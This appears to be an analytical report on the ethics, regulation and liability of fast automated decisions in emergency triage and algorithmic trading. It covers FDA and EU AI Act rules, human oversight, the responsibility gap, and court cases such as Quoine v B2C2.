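Consent rules can also make new triage tools harder to test. Singapore lets researchers enrol emergency patients without consent only if no accepted treatment exists or the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Because Singapore already has an accepted triage scale, Nord-Bronzyk and Dunn assume in *Ethical Considerations for the Translational Application and Review of Biomedical Research* that a clinical trial of the new triage tool SERP could not go ahead. Asking for consent would take time, and the sickest patients would be the least likely to give it, which would distort the results.

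The SERP researchers instead proposed a six-month silent trial, in which the software calculates scores but nurses do not see them. This puts no patient at risk and can show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether using them saves lives. The hospital could then introduce the tool into ordinary care without asking each patient for consent. Patients would have more say over a careful experiment than over the routine use of a tool whose benefits nobody has tested. US rules for some emergency research partly address this by requiring researchers to consult the community and inform the public beforehand.

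### Whether fast trading is fair

Ordinary investors can't compete with firms that react within microseconds. Seven Pillars Institute's *High Frequency Trading (2)* argues that profiting from price differences before others can react may be unethical, because everyone should, as far as possible, have the same financial information at the same time. It compares this principle to the ban on insider trading.

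Angel and McCabe (2010), in *Fairness in Financial Markets*, reply that the same rules apply to fast and slow traders. Fast firms also generally react to public information, whereas an insider uses information that others cannot legally obtain. Opportunity is still unequal, since few people can afford the equipment. But an investor who takes a minute to place an order would lose these races even if the fastest firms were a thousand times slower, and the price matters more to such an investor than who wins.

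Angel and McCabe also defend fast trading by pointing to its results. Suppose the best buyer offers $10.00 for a share and the best seller wants $10.10. A market maker then offers to buy at $10.04 and sell at $10.06. The next investor to sell gets four cents more than before, the next to buy pays four cents less, and the market maker earns two cents. In one study they cite, high-frequency traders earned $72 for every million dollars traded.

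This example supports market making more than extreme speed, since a market maker who took a full second to respond could offer the same prices. Speed still helps, because a firm that can quickly withdraw a stale offer takes less risk and can accept a smaller spread. Headlands Technologies' *Rationalizing Latency Competition in High-Frequency Trading* (2024) also argues that competition on speed lowers spreads, though Headlands is a trading firm with an interest in the answer. Computerized market making may well be cheaper for investors than human market making, but the race among computers still adds a cost, as Aquilina and colleagues' estimates for London suggest.

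Traders also have duties to each other. Spoofing is wrong at any speed because it deceives people. Detecting another investor's orders and trading ahead of them is harder to judge. Suppose a pension fund is buying 100,000 shares in small pieces, and a fast firm spots the pattern after 20,000 and buys before the fund can finish. If this raises the price of the remaining shares by two cents, the fund's members pay $1,600 more. Angel and McCabe answer that the firm is only guessing from public data and that its trades move the price to its new level sooner. But the fund may have paid for the research that showed the shares were worth buying. Baldauf and Mollner, in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, find that faster trading leads to smaller spreads but may also make prices less informative. If others can quickly copy the results of research, fewer investors will pay for it.

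The strongest objection concerns stability. The people who gain from fast trading in normal times may not be the ones who lose in a crash. Suppose an investor saves a cent a share on 100 trades of 1,000 shares each, or $1,000 in all. Another investor sells $20,000 of shares during a flash crash at 5% below their normal price and loses $1,000. The gain and loss cancel out, but the second investor gets no compensation. Market makers could be required to keep trading in a crisis in return for their profits in calm markets. But the stub quotes of 2010 show that firms can meet such a requirement in name only, and a stricter one could bankrupt them. Circuit breakers are a better answer because they do not depend on any firm's willingness to take losses.

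### How much to automate

Several frameworks are meant to help people choose which decisions to leave to machines. One is the better-than-human test, which comes from research on how people work with machines. Under this test, software should replace a person in a high-stakes decision only if it is significantly better at making it. The reason is automation bias. People stay alert when a system is obviously unreliable and stop checking when it is usually right, so the most dangerous system is one that is usually right but not significantly better than a person. The test can apply to each part of a task separately, so software might check vital signs while a nurse judges how ill the patient looks.

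A fair test also compares the software with whoever would otherwise make the decision, because a hospital can't staff every shift with its best nurses. Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on research into bail decisions, in which algorithms outperformed 90% of judges but the best 10% outperformed the algorithms, apparently because those judges used information that the algorithms lacked. Similarly, some nurses did better than TriageGO alone and others did worse.

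In *Automated decision-making*, Ivanov (2022) uses the features of a decision to determine how much human involvement it needs. Machines should act alone when decisions are quick, frequent and standardized, the context is well defined and a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues need a person in or on the loop, and those that require high transparency should be left to people.

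Nord-Bronzyk and Dunn's guidance for Singapore sets three conditions for removing people from a decision: the technology is at least as good as a person, an error poses little risk, and the improvement in speed, accuracy or cost is large. For SERP, Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues draw on principles including respect for clinicians' judgment, the best care for each patient and continuous learning. Finance has no close equivalent, but ESMA's 2026 briefing gives practical guidance on similar questions.

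The table applies each framework to two decisions: moving a patient from level 2 to level 3, and shutting down a trading program that has unexpectedly lost $2 million.

| Framework | Lowering the patient's priority | Shutting down the program |
|---|---|---|
| Better than human | The nurse decides unless software clearly does better | Software acts, if it recognizes faults better than staff do |
| Ivanov | A person decides, because the outcome is uncertain and an error serious | Unclear: the need for speed favors software, the possible harm favors a person |
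| Nord-Bronzyk and Dunn | The nurse decides, because an error could be fatal | Software may act if a needless shutdown would do little harm |
| Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues | Software advises and the nurse decides | By analogy, the trader decides |
| ESMA | By analogy, fixed limits that the nurse cannot override | Automatic limits block orders, and staff can use the kill function |

The frameworks mostly support the same decision about the patient but different decisions about the trading program. Respect for professional judgment would leave the shutdown to the trader, but Knight Capital lost heavily by relying on staff to make that decision. ESMA's approach places some limits beyond the trader's control, on the assumption that the trader may be the source of the error. The medical principles are based on the assumption that the clinician at the bedside has information the software lacks.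 Both assumptions are reasonable in the fields where they arose. A hospital could still borrow from finance by requiring a second nurse to agree before anyone lowers the priority of a patient with dangerously low oxygen.

Conditions based only on the harm from an error can also rule out machines that save lives. An implanted defibrillator would fail Nord-Bronzyk and Dunn's second condition, because a missed arrhythmia can be fatal. But waiting for a doctor would be fatal far more often. People who set conditions for time-critical decisions have to compare the harm from the machine's errors with the harm from waiting for a person to decide.

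## Legal rules for decisions too fast to review

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can check its advice, which is seldom possible in an emergency. In the European Union, an AI system's legal class depends mainly on its purpose, and adding a person to approve its output does not change that class.

### The US test for clinical software

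The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the exemption covers only software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
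2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that detects stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. A tool that recommends an urgency level to a nurse with three minutes per patient would probably fail the criterion for the same reason.

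FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The countdown experiment by Rosbach and colleagues supports this only in part.

The same kind of software can fall on either side of the line, as three pairs of FDA's examples show.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
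| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The software in the left column is not technically exempt either, because FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives one specific answer. But FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

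Clinicians sometimes have time to review an alert even when the prediction period is short. The second Epic sepsis model typically gave warnings more than an hour before clinicians acted, long enough for a nurse to look at the main reasons for the score. But for some patients clinicians will have only minutes, and nobody knows which patients those are when the alert appears, so there is a case for regulating all such alerts.

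### What changed in 2026 and what remains unclear

FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, also treated time-critical software as a device, but under the third criterion. Critics objected that the statute contains no limit based on time-criticality. In January 2026 FDA moved the limit to the fourth criterion, and the law firm Covington concludes that the overall approach stayed the same. The larger change concerned software that gives a single recommendation, because the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one made sense.

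The new basis is easier to defend, since a clinician without time cannot review anything. But the statute still does not mention time, and FDA's guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer could challenge it. The outcome would matter more for triage scores than for ward alerts, because alert software that analyzes hourly oxygen and heart rate readings also fails the first criterion. FDA regards repeated measurements as a pattern, but generally not a single set of vital signs taken at triage.

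Covington points out that FDA has still not defined "time-critical". FDA's examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days. They also include software that uses daily readings to predict hospitalization for heart failure. FDA considers this software time-critical but does not specify how far ahead it predicts. A clearer test would compare the time a clinician needs to review a decision with the time before the patient is harmed. If a review takes 10 minutes and the patient can safely wait two hours, the decision is urgent but still reviewable. FDA would also have to decide whose review time counts, since a nurse with one patient can check much more than a nurse with ten.

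Software classed as a medical device can still be sold if its manufacturer meets FDA's requirements for devices, which can include getting clearance or approval first. Implanted defibrillators are devices too, and they act when no clinician could approve a shock. Part of the checking therefore happens before the software goes on sale, rather than at the bedside.

### Emergency software under the EU AI Act

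The EU's AI Act classifies systems by the risks they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but they have to manage the risks, ensure accuracy and make human oversight possible. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose.

Point 5(d) of that list covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, sends out emergency services or sets their priorities, and AI for emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples.

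| Software | Class under the draft |
|---|---|
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognize a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue, while a person decides which to answer first | High-risk |
| Prioritizes patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords without classifying it | Not on the list |
| Estimates healing times to help a hospital manage its beds | Not on the list |
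| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperatures, without ranking them | On the list but exempt |

The Copenhagen software that checked calls for signs of cardiac arrest would clearly be high-risk. Excluding transcription software is harder to justify, because a wrong word in a transcript can mislead a call-taker as badly as a wrong classification. But a company can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into one module that transcribes calls and another that uses the transcripts to rank them, because the Commission treats the combination as a single system.

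The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. It accepted comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Some of the examples may therefore change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

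### When the rules begin to apply

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses on the list and in August 2027 for regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates.

The deadline for uses on the list is now 2 December 2027. It applies to software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches ambulances, unless the software is also a medical device that needs an outside check. It also applies to hospital software that prioritizes patients without assessing them clinically, for example by combining the nurse's triage level with the time of arrival.

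AI in regulated products, including medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale, has until 2 August 2028 to comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the vast majority of AI medical devices need such an assessment. TriageGO, which estimates a patient's risk of needing critical care, would probably need one if sold in the EU. If a manufacturer can certify a triage device alone, the list and the earlier date would apply instead.

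Software that makes clinical judgments therefore gets eight more months to comply than software that only sorts calls. This delay is less worrying because the EU's medical device rules already apply. Those rules may also take over more of the AI Act's role. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal under which the Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A supplier to private hospitals could have a reason to delay a major improvement.

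### Why trading has its own rules

Algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list. The financial uses that are listed, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, affect an individual's access to a service, whereas a trading program determines how to handle an order.

Trading was probably left out because its immediate harm is financial, while the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In its draft guidance on regulated products, the European Commission says that "purely financial loss" does not count as endangering people or property. That guidance does not govern trading, but it reflects the same distinction. A market crash can still harm people who have never traded, for instance through their pensions.

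The EU instead regulates algorithmic trading through its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, and the detailed rules on limits, monitoring and kill functions described earlier. These apply to any program that sets part of an order, whether or not it uses AI. That is an advantage, because a law limited to AI might not have covered Knight Capital's forgotten code or Citigroup's mistaken basket, neither of which involved AI in any important way.

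The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas the list already covers. Bringing trading under the high-risk rules would therefore probably take new legislation.

### What a human approver changes

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading partly by "limited or no human intervention". ESMA reads this as excluding only cases in which people determine every parameter of the order. A firm therefore still needs the tests and controls for algorithmic trading if its traders only click "approve", even if they do so for every order.

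The European Commission takes a similar view of high-risk AI. A triage tool stays in the same class whether or not a nurse confirms its output, because its purpose is the same. A supplier can claim an exemption if the software performs only a minor task, such as converting documents or preparing general information for a later assessment. Human involvement can help show that the task is minor, but requiring human approval is not enough.

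Triage scores are unlikely to qualify for the exemption. According to the Commission, software that scores or ranks cases performs more than a narrow procedural task, and software that makes a recommendation about a specific case does more than preparatory work. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health.

Even the cautious design suggested earlier, in which the nurse assigns a level first and the software raises an alert only if it estimates a much higher risk, would probably still count as high-risk under the Act. The Act exempts software that improves completed human work, but the Commission does not extend this exemption to software that produces a materially different result, such as moving a patient from level 4 to level 2.

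The two EU positions stop companies from avoiding tests and controls by adding a button for human approval. Such approval can involve little review, as when the Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. The drawback is that a supplier gets no lighter treatment even when a reviewer does catch errors. US law allows lighter treatment for effective review by a clinician, but not when time is short. EU and US law therefore treat emergency triage systems in much the same way.

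### Whether Article 14 can be met in seconds

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
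- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

The FDA doubts that a clinician in a hurry can review how software reached its result, while the EU requires the software to allow oversight by the same clinician. These positions are compatible because a clinician can oversee a result without reviewing how it was reached. A nurse who sees a grey, sweating patient can reject a low score in seconds without knowing how the software produced it. The nurse is much less likely to notice that the software consistently scores a certain group too low, because detecting that takes data from many patients.

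Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene, but how much that person can do depends on the decision.

| Decision | Can a person correct it in time? | What oversight needs |
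|---|---|---|
| A triage score | Usually, while the patient is waiting | Time to look at the patient, and authority to disagree |
| A cardiac arrest alert during a call | Yes, because the dispatcher decides | Training, and a clear sign when the software is off |
| Automatic dispatch of an ambulance | Often, by calling it back | Someone who keeps questioning the caller |
| A shock from an implanted defibrillator that uses AI | No | Tested settings, checks of its recordings and a way to switch it off |

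The defibrillator is the hardest case because no such device could comply if the Act required a chance to override every shock. The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow a more sensible reading, in which doctors control the device through its settings. No court has yet confirmed this reading.

Stopping a system safely is a different problem in an emergency department, because patients keep arriving. Staff have to be able to sort them without the software, so they need to practice the ordinary triage scale often enough to remember it. London's ambulance staff struggled to work without their computer system in 1992.

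Most emergency software can therefore meet Article 14 on paper, even if the nurse using it never has time to press the override button or act on the warning about automation bias. A supplier could test whether the oversight works by running the planted-error tests described earlier during realistic shifts and counting only correct responses made within the time to harm.

Suppliers do not yet know how much evidence of this kind regulators will expect. Those that followed an official EU standard would be presumed to comply. By October 2026, however, only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). The European Commission also plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. These would be more useful for emergency care if they specified how to measure oversight under time pressure,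 since a general instruction to keep a human involved would leave a hospital unsure whether three minutes, or thirty seconds, is enough.

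## Who is responsible when a fast decision goes wrong

Suppose triage software places a critically ill patient at level 4, a nurse accepts the score, and the patient dies in the waiting room. The nurse made the final choice, the hospital bought the software and set its threshold, and the supplier built the model. All three contributed to the death, but perhaps none had enough control to deserve the blame. Courts and regulators still have to decide who compensates the family and whether to punish anyone.

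### The responsibility gap

People normally count as responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applies this idea to machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in a building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would learn. In such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

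A nurse might have ten seconds to accept or change a triage score because eight other patients are waiting, and a trader might be watching 40 programs when one starts to lose $10,000 a second. Neither could have predicted the fault. But suppliers usually train triage tools on past records before nurses use them, rather than during use, so the supplier and the hospital can measure the errors in advance. Knight Capital's faulty router did not learn during use either.

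In another of Matthias's examples, which is closer to these cases, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, and each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, Matthias blames nobody, and society bears the loss. The nurse and the trader also get their information too late to use it well. Nobody can shorten the distance to Mars, but a hospital can give its nurses more time, and a trading firm can give each trader fewer programs to watch. In both fields, somebody usually decided how little control the nurse or trader would have.

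### Blame for the nearest person

People often blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator, however, protects the technology's reputation rather than the person using it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off backup pumps because they believed there was too much cooling water, when there was too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had left a recurring fault in the filters unrepaired. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

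The nurse with ten seconds is at similar risk, because the record will show that she accepted the score but probably not that eight patients were waiting. The trader is somewhat better protected, since regulators fined Knight and Citigroup as firms. Investigators can also go too far in excusing the operator. The safety driver in the Uber crash in Arizona had been watching television and deserved some of the blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which was also partly to blame.

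### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that a system must meet for people to remain responsible for what it does. They write mainly about autonomous weapons but extend the conditions to other machines.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed this condition because it was detecting snow in the background. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car when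 it crashes but is still responsible for having chosen to drink.

A nurse can respond to signs missing from the software's data only if there is time to look, so a ten-second limit makes the whole arrangement fail the tracking condition. It would meet the tracing condition if, for example, the head of the emergency department knew how often the tool underrates patients and took responsibility for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how weapons can fail the tracing condition. The same could happen in a hospital if the supplier's engineers know the tool's limits but leave the hospital to deal with them, and the hospital accepts responsibility but overestimates the tool.

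Trading programs can fail in the same two ways. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash failed the tracking condition because it sold without regard to price, which its owner presumably cared about. Knight failed the tracing condition because nobody there understood that the router could still run its old code.

The two conditions help to locate a failure, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody still has to decide how reliably a system must respond.

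### When the organization is responsible

The tracing condition requires one person to have both technical understanding and a sense of responsibility, which may be unrealistic in a large firm. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can weigh the reasons and controls the outcome. It can be responsible even when no member is fully to blame for the harm. A hospital makes such a choice when it decides how many nurses work each shift, and a trading firm makes one when it assigns 40 programs to one trader. The organization can also afford compensation and change the conditions that led to the error.

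Critics reply that an organization feels no guilt and that other people bear its punishment. A fine may fall on shareholders who knew nothing or, at a public hospital, on future patients. The manager who cut the staff may lose nothing. This is a good reason to give senior managers personal duties as well, but it does not justify shifting the blame back to the nurse.

### Bought algorithms and borrowed market access

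EU trading rules follow the organizational approach. If a firm buys an algorithm or outsources its operation, ESMA considers the firm "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. A contract can assign tasks such as testing and record-keeping to the supplier, but the firm remains responsible to regulators. If the supplier is based outside the EU and has no EU authorization, only the EU firm answers for compliance.

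It would be unfair to hold a firm responsible for a supplier's algorithm that it could not control. ESMA therefore expects contracts to give the firm access to the supplier's data, test documents and records, and the power to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. If the algorithm were losing $10,000 a second and the supplier's help desk took five minutes to respond, waiting for permission would cost $3 million.

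A small firm may be unable to examine a large supplier's model. ESMA lets the supplier guarantee by contract the technical requirements the firm cannot meet itself, but the firm remains ultimately responsible. The firm must also help set the limits on orders, which protect it even if it does not understand the algorithm.

A broker's responsibility can also extend to a client's algorithm. With direct electronic access, a client sends orders to an exchange through a broker's membership. The broker has to vet the client, monitor the orders in real time and apply its own pre-trade controls, which only the broker may change. Suppose a fund limits its orders to €10 million, while its broker sets a limit of €2 million based on the fund's credit. A mistaken order for €5 million would pass the fund's check, but the broker's check would stop it. If the client is an authorized EU investment firm, both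 the client and the broker are responsible for the client's compliance. Otherwise, only the broker is responsible.

The UK adds personal duties for senior managers. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the PRA expects the firms it supervises to identify a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading. The regulator can penalize that manager for a breach of the rules in his or her area, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This would be much easier to show if the manager had ignored repeated audit warnings.

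Managers keep this duty when they outsource. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for failings in overseeing a supplier before a disastrous move to a new computer system. The case did not concern trading, but the same reasoning applies to a manager who buys a trading algorithm without asking how the supplier tested it.

### What a program's author knew

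Whether a trade stands can depend on what somebody knew, which is hard to establish when two programs made the trade. The leading case is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from the Singapore Court of Appeal.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program, which then could not get prices from other exchanges. As orders on the exchange ran low, Quoine's system wrongly treated two customers as unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, another market maker, whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled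 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A court can set aside a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority examined what the program's author, Maxime Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. The court accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. The majority also held that the mistake was about how the exchange would work, not the terms of the trades. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

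The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the trades. So if Boonen had discovered the fault and left the program running to profit from it, his ignorance when he wrote it would not have helped. Refusing to look would not have helped either, because the court treats deliberate blindness as knowledge.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what Boonen would have thought if he had known the actual circumstances. The answer seemed clear, because when Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

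Mance's approach gives a fairer result in this case, but it would leave traders less certain which trades are final. He limited that problem by relying on the fact that nobody else had yet acquired rights to the bitcoin. An exchange can do more to prevent such disputes by including in its contracts a clear right to cancel trades at extreme prices, which the court did not find in Quoine's contracts.

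The ruling concerns deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose knowledge should count when a non-deterministic AI system makes the contract. The system's programmer may not know what prices it will offer, so considering only the programmer's knowledge could bring back Matthias's responsibility gap. The firm that runs the system is a better candidate, since it can watch what the system does and stop it.

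### The clinician's dilemma

Doctors may face a claim for misdiagnosis if they follow wrong AI advice, or for disregarding the advice if they reject it when it is correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reports that most doctors would rely on their own or a colleague's judgment if their decision conflicted with the AI's recommendation.

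Experiments with mock jurors suggest that missing something an AI detected can be legally risky for a doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as a brain bleed. When an AI had detected what the radiologist missed, 72.9% blamed the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells such software. When the AI had missed the bleed too, half sided with the patient, and a third did if they also learned the AI's error rate.

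The same research group then tested whether the point at which a radiologist reads a scan affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after. If the two groups were equal in size, the 22-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points. AJMC (2026), a US journal on managed care, notes that a second reading may not reduce liability when the AI misses the problem. A second reading also takes time, so it is of little use for decisions made in seconds.

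Responsibility depends heavily on whether the AI recommends the usual treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The researchers included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

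| Average rating | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

All three groups judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it. When the advice was unusual, whether the doctor accepted it made no meaningful difference to their judgments. This weakens the common worry that malpractice law will stop doctors from following unusual AI advice. But the participants rated how reasonable a decision was rather than reaching a verdict, and the doctor in the story was not in a hurry. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the US participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

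Juries see an unrepresentative sample of decisions. A nurse may correctly dismiss many false sepsis alerts, but only a patient whose alert was right has a reason to sue. The jury may think the nurse ignored a clear warning. Nurses who expect this may act on every alert, which protects them legally but takes time from other patients. The Brown experiment suggests that telling the jury how often the system is wrong could help.

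### Claims against hospitals and manufacturers

In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, so patients often sue the hospital instead of the nurse. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it installed a tool without checking its errors or left one nurse with too many patients. The hospital's own negligence matters most when the nurse did as well as anyone could have in ten seconds.

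Claims against a manufacturer usually depend on a defect in the product. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of approval, which implanted defibrillators need, blocks most claims under state law. Software cleared through the FDA's lighter process generally lacks this protection.

EU member states must apply a new product liability directive to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect is likely can be enough.

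Several of these rules address the problems that Matthias and Elish describe. Courts judging whether software is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. If a defect and a nurse's mistake together harm a patient, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. A hospital that substantially modifies the software, perhaps by retraining it, can become liable as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so investors cannot use it against the supplier of a faulty trading program.

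A tool can give a wrong output without being defective. Suppose a good triage tool misses 5% of critically ill patients, its supplier disclosed this, and the nurse acted reasonably. A patient in that 5% may have no successful claim against anyone. Countries can close this gap by compensating patients without requiring proof of fault, as New Zealand does for injuries from medical treatment. However, hospitals and suppliers may have less reason to prevent errors if they do not bear the cost.

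### Records that show what happened

Any fair judgment depends on reconstructing the decision. In the example below, the nurse overrides the software.

| Record | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Heart rate 96, oxygen 95%, abdominal pain | Whether the software had correct and complete data |
| Version | Model 4.2, level 2 threshold of 5% | Whether a recent change caused the error |
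| Output | Level 3, 2% risk of critical care | What the software recommended |
| Time shown | Calculated at 14:02:10, on screen at 14:02:50 | How long the nurse had to review it |
| Human response | Changed to level 2 at 14:03:05 | Who decided, and when |
| Reason | Grey and sweating | What the nurse knew that the software did not |

The time shown is easy to overlook, but without it the nurse would seem to have had 55 seconds to respond instead of 15. The hospital should also record how many patients were waiting, since that may explain a hasty decision. It has to save the output as well as the version, because a language model can give a different answer when investigators run it again. In trading, ESMA requires firms to timestamp, approve and record every material change to an algorithm. Knight could have used such a record to see which servers had the new code.

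*Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, with a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. If software requires a reason only for overrides, agreeing is easier, which encourages automation bias. But typing a reason for every patient would take too long. At 30 seconds each, a department with 200 patients a day would spend 100 minutes on it. Nurses could instead pick a reason from a short list when they override a score, and explain only a random sample of the scores they accept.

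Chiodo and colleagues argue that arrangements that give people more influence are harder to explain afterwards. If a trader can only stop a program, investigators need little more than a record of when the trader stopped it. If a doctor exchanges 20 messages with a language model, investigators need the whole conversation and may still not know whether the error originated with the doctor or the model. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to distinguish between these arrangements so that courts do not scapegoat people who had little influence.

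Organizations also need to keep records for as long as someone might ask for them. Under the EU AI Act, organizations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Patients in England generally have three years to bring a negligence claim, and children have longer. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could lose the only evidence that its nurse had 15 seconds to decide.
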